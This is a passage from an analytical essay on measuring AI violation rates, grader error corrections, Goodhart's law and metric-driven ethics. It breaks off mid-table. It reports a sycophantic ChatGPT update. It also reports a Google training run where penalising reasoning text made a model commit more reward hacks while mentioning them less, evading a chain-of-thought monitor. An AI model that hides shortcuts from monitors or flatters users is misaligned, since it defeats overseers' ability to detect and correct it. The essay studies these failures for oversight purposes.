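Measuring rare violations also requires large samples. If the true rate is 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain about 10 violations, and the 95% interval will run from roughly 0.04% to 0.16%. A sample may contain no violations even when the true rate is above zero. The chance of this in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true rate, and it falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding no violations in 2,000 cases therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.15%. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 trials per model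 typically produced no failure, and measuring the rates of two models directly would have taken a few hundred thousand trials. Meta publishes only an upper limit when it finds too few violations for a precise estimate.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. To get more out of each label, the system oversamples posts with many views and posts that a separate model rates as risky. The estimate corrects for this by giving a post with ten times the usual chance of selection a tenth of the usual weight. The method puts 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample without biasing the estimate. A language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy, which is enough to detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5%.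 The results correlate only weakly with users' confirmed reports, so counting reports would be a poor substitute.

### What AI developers publish

OpenAI has published several kinds of figure about ChatGPT that are easy to confuse. The table draws on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). An answer is compliant if it fully meets OpenAI's written guidelines for sensitive conversations.

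| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Compliant answers on hard tests, before and after an update | Estimated fall in non-compliant answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 50% → 97% | about 80% |

The table doesn't give the violation rate, which is the share of real answers that break the guidelines. The share of users describes what people bring to ChatGPT, not how ChatGPT answers. The test scores describe the answers, but OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The last column comes from real use, but it gives only a relative change. A fall of 65% could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

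OpenAI also tests its models against its Model Spec, a public document on how they should behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts to test 225 clauses. A language model scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short rubric, and the answer counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

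Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important a clause is or how often it matters in practice. With fewer than three prompts per clause, a model could break one rule consistently and hardly lower its score. The difference between 89% and 87% may also be chance, since the margin of error on each score would be about 2.5 points even if the prompts were a random sample. The older models were also graded partly on rules that OpenAI wrote after training them.

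In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan wants developers to report how well their models follow such documents both before and after release. This would fill the gap in OpenAI's figures. Chan also sees a risk that developers under pressure to show good results will make their rules vaguer or drop the ones that are hard for models to follow.

### How false alarms outnumber rare violations

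Most of these measures rely on graders, and even a good grader can badly distort the measured rate of a rare violation. Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the same as recall, and specificity is the share of compliant items that the grader passes, or one minus its false positive rate. Suppose the council's chatbot breaks a rule in 0.1% of its answers, and a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity reads 100,000 of them.

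| | Breaks the rule | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Passed | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The grader flags 1.09% of the answers, almost eleven times the true violation rate, and only about 8% of its flags are correct. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged 0.05% of users for suicidal planning, a third of the 0.15% of users the company reported would be false alarms.

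Real graders can do worse. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested software for checking the references in scientific papers. About 24 of every 25 references that GPT-5.1 flagged were fine when 2% of all references were bad. At MagicSchool, graders recorded 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those failures.

### Correcting the rate

If an operator knows how often its grader errs, it can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one. The flagged rate *q* combines correct flags and false alarms:

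*q* = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for screening tests. Applied to the example, it gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.1%, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models, and adds confidence intervals and a method for choosing which answers people should label to estimate the grader's accuracy.

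The correction is only as good as the estimate of that accuracy. The next table shows what happens if the operator assumes a specificity of 99% and the true value is slightly different.

| Actual specificity | Answers flagged | Corrected estimate, assuming 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | 0.99% | −0.01% |
| 99.0% | 1.09% | 0.10% |
| 98.9% | 1.19% | 0.21% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate changes the expected number of false alarms by about 100 per 100,000 answers. That is as many as there are real violations, so the error roughly doubles the estimated violation rate or makes it negative.

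To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 compliant answers. If they instead labelled a random sample of 38,000 answers and counted the violations, they would know the true rate to within about 0.03 points and wouldn't need the grader. A better plan is to have them read the 1,089 flagged answers. They would confirm about 90 violations, and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives 100, or 0.1%, with a margin of about 0.02 points. This estimate doesn't depend on specificity, and an error in sensitivity has a smaller effect. If the true rate were 0.1% but the grader caught only 80% of violations, dividing by 90% would give an estimate of 0.09%.

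Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate, and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula once the grader's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For a measured rate of 0.1%, that threshold is one mistake in 10,000 compliant posts. When the rate jumps, staff run the grader again on the same posts and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change as real.

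Comparing two models adds another difficulty, because a grader may be better at judging one than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader's quality by *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The correction divides by *J*, so a small *J* greatly magnifies any error in the inputs. Fiedler had graders mark two models' answers to biology questions. One grader had a *J* of 0.38 for one model and 0.09, hardly better than guessing, for the other. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

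Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, coped better with weak graders:

estimate = rate in the human labels + λ × (grader's rate on all answers − grader's rate on the human-labelled answers)

The estimate starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust it. The weight λ on this adjustment depends on how informative the grader is, so a useless grader gets a weight near zero. However, people must label answers from each model separately.

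Fiedler sensibly recommends checking *J* before trusting a corrected figure, but a high *J* isn't enough when violations are rare. The council's grader has a *J* of 0.89, and a tiny change in specificity still doubled its estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how far typical practice is from the precision required. It estimates a grader's specificity at 96.8% from 94 examples, 3 of which the grader got wrong, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. This may be precise enough for something common, but it would be useless for a violation rate of 0.1%.

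### Making the grader stricter about what it flags

To deal with false alarms, MagicSchool began running most of its graders several times on the same answer and reporting a failure only if every run agreed. If mistakes were independent, three runs would raise a specificity of 99% to 99.9999% and lower a sensitivity of 90% to 73%. Mistakes are not independent when the same model applies the same rubric each time, so both effects are smaller in practice.

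MagicSchool also chose a suitable model for each grader and softened many of the rubrics. Before these changes, the graders raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases, and 24 of the flags were correct. Afterwards they raised 88, and 43 were correct. To check that the graders still caught serious failures, the team wrote 570 blatant ones, and the new graders caught them all. That is reassuring, but some graders were tested on as few as 12 of these cases, so it would be hard to rule out a true sensitivity of 75% for those graders, even on blatant failures.

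Such changes make a violation rate hard to compare over time. The grader for shallow answers flagged 55% of the test cases before the change and 0.12% after it, although the answers were the same. In an earlier incident, a supplier upgraded the model behind the grader for factual accuracy, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. An operator that publishes a trend should therefore keep old samples and regrade them whenever the grader changes.

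### When the rule is wrong or changes

Even a perfect grader measures only whether the system followed the rule. If the council's policy were to stop payments to everyone the model flags, the system could follow it every time and leave honest claimants unable to pay their rent. A rule's violation rate is only a performance metric unless the rule protects something people are owed.

Facebook (2019) compared prevalence, the share of views that break a rule, to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The comparison explains the arithmetic well, but it is misleading because a platform can lower prevalence by relaxing its rules, whereas relaxing the limit on nitrogen dioxide does not change how much of the gas is in the air. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants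 and LGBTQ people. If 100 of every 100,000 views break a rule and a new version permits 40 of them, prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.06%, even though users see the same content.

Stricter rules raise the measured violation rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight rise in the violative view rate to a tougher policy on online gambling in early 2025. The tougher policy may have made YouTube better for its viewers even though the rate rose. Grading the same sample under both versions of a policy would separate the effect of the new wording from any change in the content. Pinterest does something similar by keeping each version of a policy and relabeling old posts so that the figures stay comparable.

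### Conflicting rules, and the letter and purpose of a rule

Two rules can conflict. In one of Guo and Wolfe's test prompts, a developer has told a chatbot to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The Model Spec ranks developers' instructions above users', so one haiku is the compliant answer, and a grader can check for it almost mechanically. Without such a ranking, the chatbot would break a rule whatever it did. If two unranked rules conflict in 2% of conversations, their violation rates must add up to at least 2%, and at that minimum an operator could lower one only by raising the other.

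Many conflicts between norms require balancing them rather than ranking them. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to respond with empathy to users who show signs of delusion, and also to avoid affirming unfounded beliefs. If a frightened user writes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts, a blunt denial would lack empathy and warm agreement would affirm the delusion. A good answer has to meet both requirements, and grading each one separately as pass or fail would not measure how well the answer balances them. Chan notes that it is easier to assess whether a model never produces a certain kind of content than whether it balances two principles well.

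A system can also follow a rule exactly while defeating its purpose. Suppose the council requires its chatbot to give a helpline number whenever someone mentions self-harm. A program can check this exactly, but a chatbot that always gives the number will have a violation rate of zero even if the rest of its answer is cold or dangerous. Narrowing an open standard to what software can detect has the same weakness. If a letter counts as respectful whenever it uses the claimant's title and surname, a letter that addresses Mrs Khan correctly but calls her a liar will pass the check.

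Pinterest's graders run into a milder form of this problem. According to Dobi and colleagues, most of the posts the graders wrongly flag are borderline material that stays just within the written policy but probably still makes the site worse for users. Pinterest counts these flags as errors because the metric is supposed to follow the policy as written. This keeps the figure consistent, but it also means that a platform could fill up with borderline posts without its violation rate rising.

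A platform can also err by removing too much. Deleting every doubtful post would lower prevalence, which doesn't count the innocent posts removed. Meta therefore also publishes the precision of its enforcement, and each figure means little without the other. In mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in twelve was a mistake.

### When graders disagree

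The correction for graders' errors assumes that each item has a right answer, which is doubtful for open standards. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge ChatGPT's answers in serious mental health situations, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. That agreement is weaker than it seems, because two people who each approved 80% of the answers at random would agree 68% of the time.

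Suppose two clinicians read 100 answers. Both approve 60, both object to 14, and they disagree on the other 26. The violation rate is 14% if a violation requires both clinicians to object and 40% if it requires only one. A third clinician with a casting vote would produce a figure in between, which would depend partly on who that clinician was. With this much disagreement, it makes no sense to report a grader's specificity to a tenth of a percentage point.

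Some of these splits are mistakes, as when one clinician reads too quickly or misses a sentence in the guidelines, and changes her mind when a colleague points it out. But two clinicians may also read the same answer with equal care and disagree about whether a chatbot should respect a distressed adult's wish not to discuss treatment. More training might make them agree, but only because someone had decided the question for them. An operator can often distinguish the two situations by having the graders exchange reasons and vote again. Pinterest does a version of this for widely seen posts that its grader flags day after day, with experts deciding whether each is a false alarm, a new kind of threat, or a sign that the policy is ambiguous.

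Majority votes hide such disagreements, and some rubrics remove them altogether. MagicSchool instructs about half of its graders to pass an answer if the violation is a judgement call, which suits a small team that needs to find flagrant failures quickly. But it also means that the companionship grader, which checks whether chatbots encourage pupils to become attached to them, passes answers that sensible teachers would disagree about. MagicSchool records answers on which repeated runs of a grader disagreed, though runs of one model don't reliably show what teachers would dispute. Alongside the violation rate, an operator could publish the share of answers on which its human graders disagreed, to show how much of the apparent conformity is contested.

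## What is lost when ethical assessment becomes a tracked indicator

An organisation with perfectly accurate figures for fairness gaps, harm and rule-breaking could still use them badly. Critics of ethical indicators object more to using such figures to guide decisions than to calculating them. Some of their arguments are predictions about how organisations behave, and events at OpenAI and Google help to test these. Other arguments would apply even to a well-run organisation with accurate data.

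### What nobody measures loses weight

The simplest of these arguments is about attention:

1. An organisation has limited attention, and it gives more to what it tracks than to what it doesn't.
2. Some ethical concerns are much easier to measure than others.
3. How easily a concern can be measured has little to do with how much it matters.
4. Therefore, steering by indicators draws attention away from some concerns that matter more than those on the dashboard.

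The second premise is well supported, since four principles account for about 90% of published measures of AI ethics. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) defends the third, arguing that people tend to collect data only superficially related to their goal because such data are cheap. Short-term results are also easier to measure than long-term ones. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives the example of Wells Fargo, a US bank that treated sales of extra products to existing customers as a sign of lasting relationships. Under intense pressure to raise that number, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without customers' consent.

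### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

In the last stage of training, OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the highly rated ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

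Before OpenAI released the model, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. The company had to choose between good figures and a few testers' impressions, and it went with the figures and released the model.

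By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block future launches, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when user tests looked good.

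The episode fits the argument about attention, but it also shows why several good figures can provide little more evidence than one. Users' ratings helped train the model and were also among the measures in the user test that supported its release. If users rate flattery highly, both the training and the test will favour a flattering model, so the good test result was not independent evidence.

OpenAI described this case because the testers' impressions had proved right, so it is not evidence that such impressions are usually right. Suppose one update in twenty is bad, and testers feel uneasy about all the bad ones and a fifth of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 5 bad ones and 19 good ones, so about four in five objections would be false alarms. Delaying 19 harmless updates for more testing may still be worthwhile to stop 5 that feed users' anger or self-doubt.

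Adding indicators helps once a problem has come to light, as it had when OpenAI started adding tests for sycophancy. But the next problem will also begin without a test, and until someone writes one, the only warning may be a person's sense that something is wrong.

### Value capture

Rewards and deadlines explain much of the pull of a number, but people can also come to care about the number itself. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on a European holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they had not reached the daily step goals on their fitness trackers. Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, happens under three conditions:

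- A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
- Their surroundings, often an institution, offer a simplified version of those values, such as a score.
- The simplified version comes to dominate their reasoning, without any adaptation to their own situation.

Groups can suffer from value capture too. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very concerned about their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. An organisation therefore can't prevent value capture merely by leaving a metric out of staff bonuses.

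The form most relevant to monitoring is what Nguyen calls application capture, in which people still describe their values as before but use the metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. This would happen at the council if it still sincerely said that it wanted to treat claimants fairly, but its managers judged whether last year was fair only by the gap in false positive rates.

Nguyen contrasts this with the controlled use of a proxy. Someone who wants to feel fitter can aim for a number of steps each day, provided that she stops after a few months to ask whether she does feel fitter, and changes the target if she doesn't. By the same reasoning, an institution needs a description of the value in words, kept separate from the metric. It also needs people who regularly compare the two, for example by reading a sample of files and asking claimants how the council treated them, and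 who have the authority to change or drop the metric. An outsider could ask when the institution last reviewed the metric. A council that has tracked the same gap for ten years without questioning it is probably not in control of its proxy.

All this has a drawback, since metrics are useful to institutions partly because they are fixed and easy to share. Nguyen accepts that a standard measure is sometimes worth the loss of subtlety. That seems right for comparing councils, where everyone has to use the same definition, but a council doesn't have to judge its own conduct by the same number.

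### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Central banks had tried to restrain inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had moved with it, and in most cases the relationship then disappeared. The best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Applied to ethical indicators, the argument runs as follows:

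1. An ethical indicator is a proxy, and it goes along with the underlying concern only while people behave as they did before anyone rewarded it.
2. Once an organisation rewards better readings, people look for ways to produce them.
3. Some of those ways do nothing for the underlying concern, and they are often the cheapest.
4. Therefore, the readings will improve more than the thing they are meant to track, and may improve while it gets worse.

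"Goodhart's law" covers several different processes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises a division by Manheim and Garrabrant into four.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example at the council |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The indicator contains error, so the best reading is partly luck. | The council picks the chatbot version with the fewest complaints, which had an easy month. |
| Extremal | The relationship holds for ordinary values and fails at extreme ones. | Faster appeals help claimants until reviewers spend two minutes on each. |
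| Causal | The indicator and the concern share a cause, so changing one leaves the other alone. | Careful caseworkers write longer letters, but an order to write longer letters makes nobody careful. |
| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the indicator. | Staff record complaints as "enquiries". |

The regressional kind requires no bad behaviour, and it is often mild. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a very simple model:

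*M* = *G* + ξ

Here *M* is the measurement, *G* is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Suppose *G* and ξ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and ξ averages zero. Then, on average, half of any lead in *M* reflects a real lead in *G*. A chatbot version that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average. The score overstates the improvement, but choosing by it still tends to pick a better version.

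The result can be much worse when a few discrepancies are very large. Suppose the true quality of the council's chatbot versions is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the grader measures it exactly, except that one version in a hundred triggers a fault that adds 100 points. Versions without the fault that score between 90 and 100 have an average quality of 95. Versions with the fault score between 100 and 200, but their average quality is only 50. If the council tests 100 versions and picks the highest scorer, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the fault, in which case a faulty version will win. The paper calls this a strong Goodhart's law, in which the measurement and the goal move in opposite directions among the top scores.

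Causal failures are easy to mistake for progress. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, so longer answers tend to be better. A model trained to score well with a grader that rewards length will write longer answers that are no more informative.

People have long manipulated metrics deliberately outside computing. In the 2000s, English hospitals had targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky report that some hospitals cancelled operations to move staff to emergency care, kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in corridors and counted them as beds. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. Some patients may have misremembered, but given these practices, the official figure is unlikely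 to be the accurate one.

A distorted indicator may still do good. Even if 69% was the true figure, the target might have raised it from something lower, and the comparison with the survey can't rule this out. The mild version of the mathematics also suggests that a distorted indicator can help. Not every target should therefore be treated as useless, but ethical indicators are in a worse position than most, because an operator usually produces the figures about itself and the people who could contradict them seldom see the data. In England, the discrepancy was discovered because someone surveyed the patients, whose answers no hospital controlled. An operator can similarly keep a second measure that nobody has a reason to improve.

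### A penalty on the wrong text

Goodhart's law is especially relevant to machine learning because training consists of adjusting a model until a measure improves. An accident at Google gives a clear example involving reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the task. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or software can check it for signs of such shortcuts.

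*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| | Change during the training run |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
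| Features of the solutions that indicate hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored this model by searching its reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have reported a 61% improvement while the problem was growing. At the start, 112 of every 1,000 hacks were silent, meaning that a reader of the reasoning would miss them. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, those 1,000 hacks became 1,260 by the end, and about 459 were silent, roughly four times as many as before.

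In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Talking about a shortcut is a sign of taking one, and penalising that talk rewards the model for leaving shortcuts unmentioned. The model didn't need a plan to deceive anyone for this to happen. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

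This was a small training run, and Google says it was not part of any production model, so the figures don't show how often released systems conceal shortcuts. They still matter for production monitoring because operators update their models. A team that trains its next version to trigger fewer monitor alerts applies the same kind of pressure, and the monitor may stop working when its readings look best.

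### The person inside the total

Even an indicator that nobody manipulates leaves something out, because it adds people together:

1. An organisation that wrongs someone owes a remedy to that person in particular.
2. A rate stays the same whichever people are behind it, and a better result for one person can offset a worse one for another.
3. Therefore, an organisation that judges its conduct only by rates can't tell whether it has given anyone what it owes her.

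In the earlier example, the council wrongly stopped payments to 200 people in one year and 150 in the next. The improvement does not weaken the complaint of anyone among the 150. The council may never have wronged any of them before, in which case the second year was worse for all of them. A target can even make their position harder, because if the dashboard counts successful appeals as errors, every manager has a small reason to hope that appeals fail.

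But the council needs totals to choose between procedures. If one will wrong 200 people and the other 150, someone who refused to count would have no obvious reason to prefer the second. This is a strong objection to rejecting aggregation in general. After choosing the better procedure, though, the council still has to find the 150 people wronged, restore their payments and cover the costs of the delay. It has to check their individual files to know whether it has put the mistakes right.

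### Reasons that a person can dispute

A claimant who has lost her payments also wants to know why, and a good error rate doesn't tell her:

1. An institution that imposes a burden on someone owes her a reason for doing so that she can check and dispute.
2. A rate describes how often decisions of a certain type are right, and includes no fact about her that she could dispute.
3. Therefore, an institution can't meet this duty by publishing good rates.

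A woman flagged by a council's system can respond if the council tells her that the housing register shows her at two addresses in March, because she can produce the lease for one of them that ended in February. If the council tells her only that two thirds of its flags are correct, she has no specific claim to dispute.

Thomas and Uminsky mention teachers who lost their jobs because of test-based ratings, although others had called them creative and motivating. They note that cheating can cause such results. Suppose a class would score 60 points on an honest test, but last year's teacher altered the answer sheets to give it 75. An honest successor raises the class to 65, but the scores show a 10-point drop. She can't defend herself with only her own low rating, but if the school district shows her both scores, she can question the 75.

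A claimant who learns that a third of all flags are mistaken has good grounds to demand a closer look at hers. The error rate helps her challenge the use of the model, but she still needs the facts of her own case to challenge the decision. An official may decide on a hunch and invent the reason later, but she can at least test that reason against the record.

### A well-run system with a terrible purpose

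*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) uses satire to make a different objection. An imaginary company responds to an ageing population and a shortage of farmland by turning elderly people into a nutritious slurry and selling it as food. It starts with volunteers, paying their families generously, but automates the selection when too few come forward. The system uses image recognition on photographs of people below a "connectivity threshold" to select those who appear to be over 60. The paper then describes a version of this system that is fair, accountable and transparent but still kills people.

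Without the joke, the argument is short:

1. The usual ethical indicators describe how a system carries out its purpose.
2. A system can carry out a wrongful purpose fairly, accountably and transparently.
3. Therefore, good readings on those indicators don't show that the system should exist.

Adding a count of deaths to the dashboard would expose the problem with the slurry plant on its first day, but only if somebody had classed the deaths as harm rather than output. The people who choose the indicators usually work for the organisation whose purpose is in question. Real disputes are also less clear-cut. Some benefit recipients in Amsterdam thought a fraud model disproportionate from the start, and no fairness figure could have satisfied them.

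The same engineer could say that we can't use a brake test to decide whether to build the road either, and nobody blames the test. This is a good defence of the metrics, provided someone else is asking whether to build the road and has the power to stop it. The satire targets organisations that have come to treat passing the tests as permission.

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) updates the satire with a language model that selects its victims according to the values of whichever society it serves. It notes that earlier proposals chose infants and later ones the elderly, and offers to accommodate every preference. It criticizes the hope that a system becomes acceptable once it reflects the full range of people's values, because consulting people about whom to select does not replace asking whether anyone should be selected.

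### What numbers do that judgement can't

None of this would justify going back to unaided judgement, whose own faults can continue for years if nobody measures them. The clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI often disagreed with each other, and nobody had measured the biases of Amsterdam's caseworkers until the city built a model to compare them with.

Many injustices also can't be seen in any single case. Suppose the council has 40 caseworkers, each of whom sees 50 honest claimants from each of two groups in a year, and that they wrongly suspect 10% of one group and 20% of the other. A typical caseworker would wrongly suspect 5 people from one group and 10 from the other. That difference could easily be chance, so she might find nothing to worry about even if she carefully reviewed every file she had handled. Across the council, the totals would be 200 and 400 out of 2,000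 in each group, a difference too large to plausibly be chance.

Figures also give outsiders something to check. A hospital's promise to see patients promptly is too vague to disprove, but a survey can contradict a claim that 90% of them waited less than four hours. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, an industry case study, adds that organisations need a baseline for ethical judgements and want to show tangible progress. That wish can encourage gaming of the figures, but it also gives managers a reason to pay for the work. Manheim, who has written a good deal about how metrics fail, says they make evaluation possible and have helped improve medicine, education and business.

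This defence is very strong against anyone who wants to abolish ethical metrics. It is weaker against the arguments about remedies, reasons and purposes, because a critic can accept all of it and still say that the wronged claimant needs her money back. It also gives some support to the worry about neglected concerns, because as metrics get better at exposing one kind of injustice, the other kinds depend more on someone noticing them without the help of metrics.

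### How far the proposed remedies go

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics together, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people affected. Manipulating several metrics at once is harder than manipulating one. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. This is sensible advice against deliberate gaming, but how much several metrics help depends on how independent they are. The advice would not have stopped the ChatGPT update, which passed several kinds of test that all missed the same problem.

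Qualitative accounts address the problem at OpenAI more directly, but the company already had some. Its testers had voiced their unease, and it overrode them because the other evidence was quantitative. Collecting impressions therefore isn't enough unless the organisation decides in advance what they can stop. Thomas and Uminsky want the people affected to help develop the metrics from the beginning, which should help with neglected concerns and bad definitions. This answers the objection about purpose only if those people can also reject the project. Thomas and Uminsky support their advice with examples of failure but don't compare organisations that follow it with those that don't.

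Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, want institutions to monitor the metrics themselves. They also favour several measures over a single score, and add three proposals:

- A review involving engineers, independent researchers and affected users would periodically ask who is being harmed, what would count as failure and who has standing to raise the question.
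- Overseers would look for signs that a metric is wearing out, such as scores that bunch near the top or gains that don't appear in real use.
- Every major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless someone shows that it still works.

The search for signs of wear is the most useful of these for live monitoring, because it lets an operator test for the effect Goodhart's law describes. At Google, the drop in talk of shortcuts looked suspicious only when compared with a separate measure of the shortcuts themselves. The review also comes close to meeting the requirements of Nguyen's controlled use of a proxy.

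The essay is less convincing when it treats the decay of metrics as inevitable. Its main evidence is that public benchmarks ended up in the training data of language models. A deployed fraud model doesn't adapt to the council's monthly error rate unless somebody retrains or replaces it with that rate in mind, so an indicator could remain informative for a long time if nobody is rewarded for improving it. One of the essay's examples also seems to weaken its argument. US regulators ask makers of AI-enabled medical devices to say in advance how they will change a device and how they will assess the changes. This makes the device easier to update, but it fixes the means of assessment beforehand instead of questioning them.

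Sunset clauses could also allow an operator to let a metric lapse just as it becomes embarrassing. Calculating the old and new figures side by side for a year would make this harder to hide. To check the people who check the metrics, Gasser and colleagues suggest using several evaluators with different incentives. Their example of the Hubble Space Telescope supports this. Its mirror passed its tests because the testing instruments were badly calibrated, and no effective independent check revealed the error. A second, separate measurement would have been more useful than another oversight body.

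Some remedies for gaming make decisions harder to dispute. Manheim suggests keeping metrics secret, choosing them at random or settling on them only afterwards, so that nobody knows what to manipulate. He acknowledges that this raises problems of fairness and transparency. Those problems are severe for an ethical metric, because a claimant can't object to a definition of wrongful treatment that she isn't allowed to read. The council could avoid most of the conflict by publishing the definition and keeping secret only which files an auditor will open.

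## Thresholds, alarms and who decides what a reading means

Every alarm needs a threshold. An operator can calculate the size of a gap in false positive rates and how easily chance could have produced it, but somebody still has to decide how large a gap people should have to accept.

### What a threshold decides

Suppose the council sets its threshold at a gap of 5 percentage points, and the group with the higher false positive rate contains 1,800 honest claimants. If the gap were just under 5 points, the council would wrongly flag almost 90 more of them than it would at the other group's rate, and nobody would have to respond. With a threshold of 2 points, that number would be almost 36. Statistics can help the council estimate how many false alarms each threshold would cause, especially if it repeats the test every week, but deciding whether to tolerate 36 or 90 extra wrongly flagged people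 is a moral choice.

An operator that takes the threshold from its data is still making this choice. Using last year's gap plus a small margin treats last year's gap as acceptable, however it arose. If the operator instead raises an alarm whenever a gap is statistically significant, the threshold depends on the size of the group. Suppose the majority is very large and has a false positive rate of 10%. A gap then becomes significant at about 0.4 percentage points for a minority with 20,000 honest claimants and at about 4 points for a minority with 200, so the smaller group would have to put up with a gap ten times as large before anyone acted.

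Anyone who sets a threshold by size alone also assumes that the largest gaps are the worst. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) examines whether the cases with the largest disparities are the ones people would put first.

Whoever sets the threshold decides what some people must bear for the benefit of others. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) calls for an organisation's management to state which "regulatory, reputational, and other risks" it will tolerate. This is better than leaving the choice to an engineer who accepts a default setting, but a company's willingness to risk its own reputation doesn't entitle it to decide how often innocent people come under suspicion. Elected councillors have a better claim to decide that, although benefit claimants would need their own say because they are a minority of voters.

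### One retrained model, three decisions

An organisation can weigh an ethical reading against performance, require it to stay within a limit, or treat it as a reason to investigate. Suppose the council retrains its fraud model and tests both versions on the same 10,000 past claims, of which 1,000 were fraudulent. Group A has 7,200 honest claimants and group B has 1,800.

| | Old model | Retrained model |
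|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 96% |
| Frauds missed | 186 | 112 |
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged in group A | 288 (4%) | 144 (2%) |
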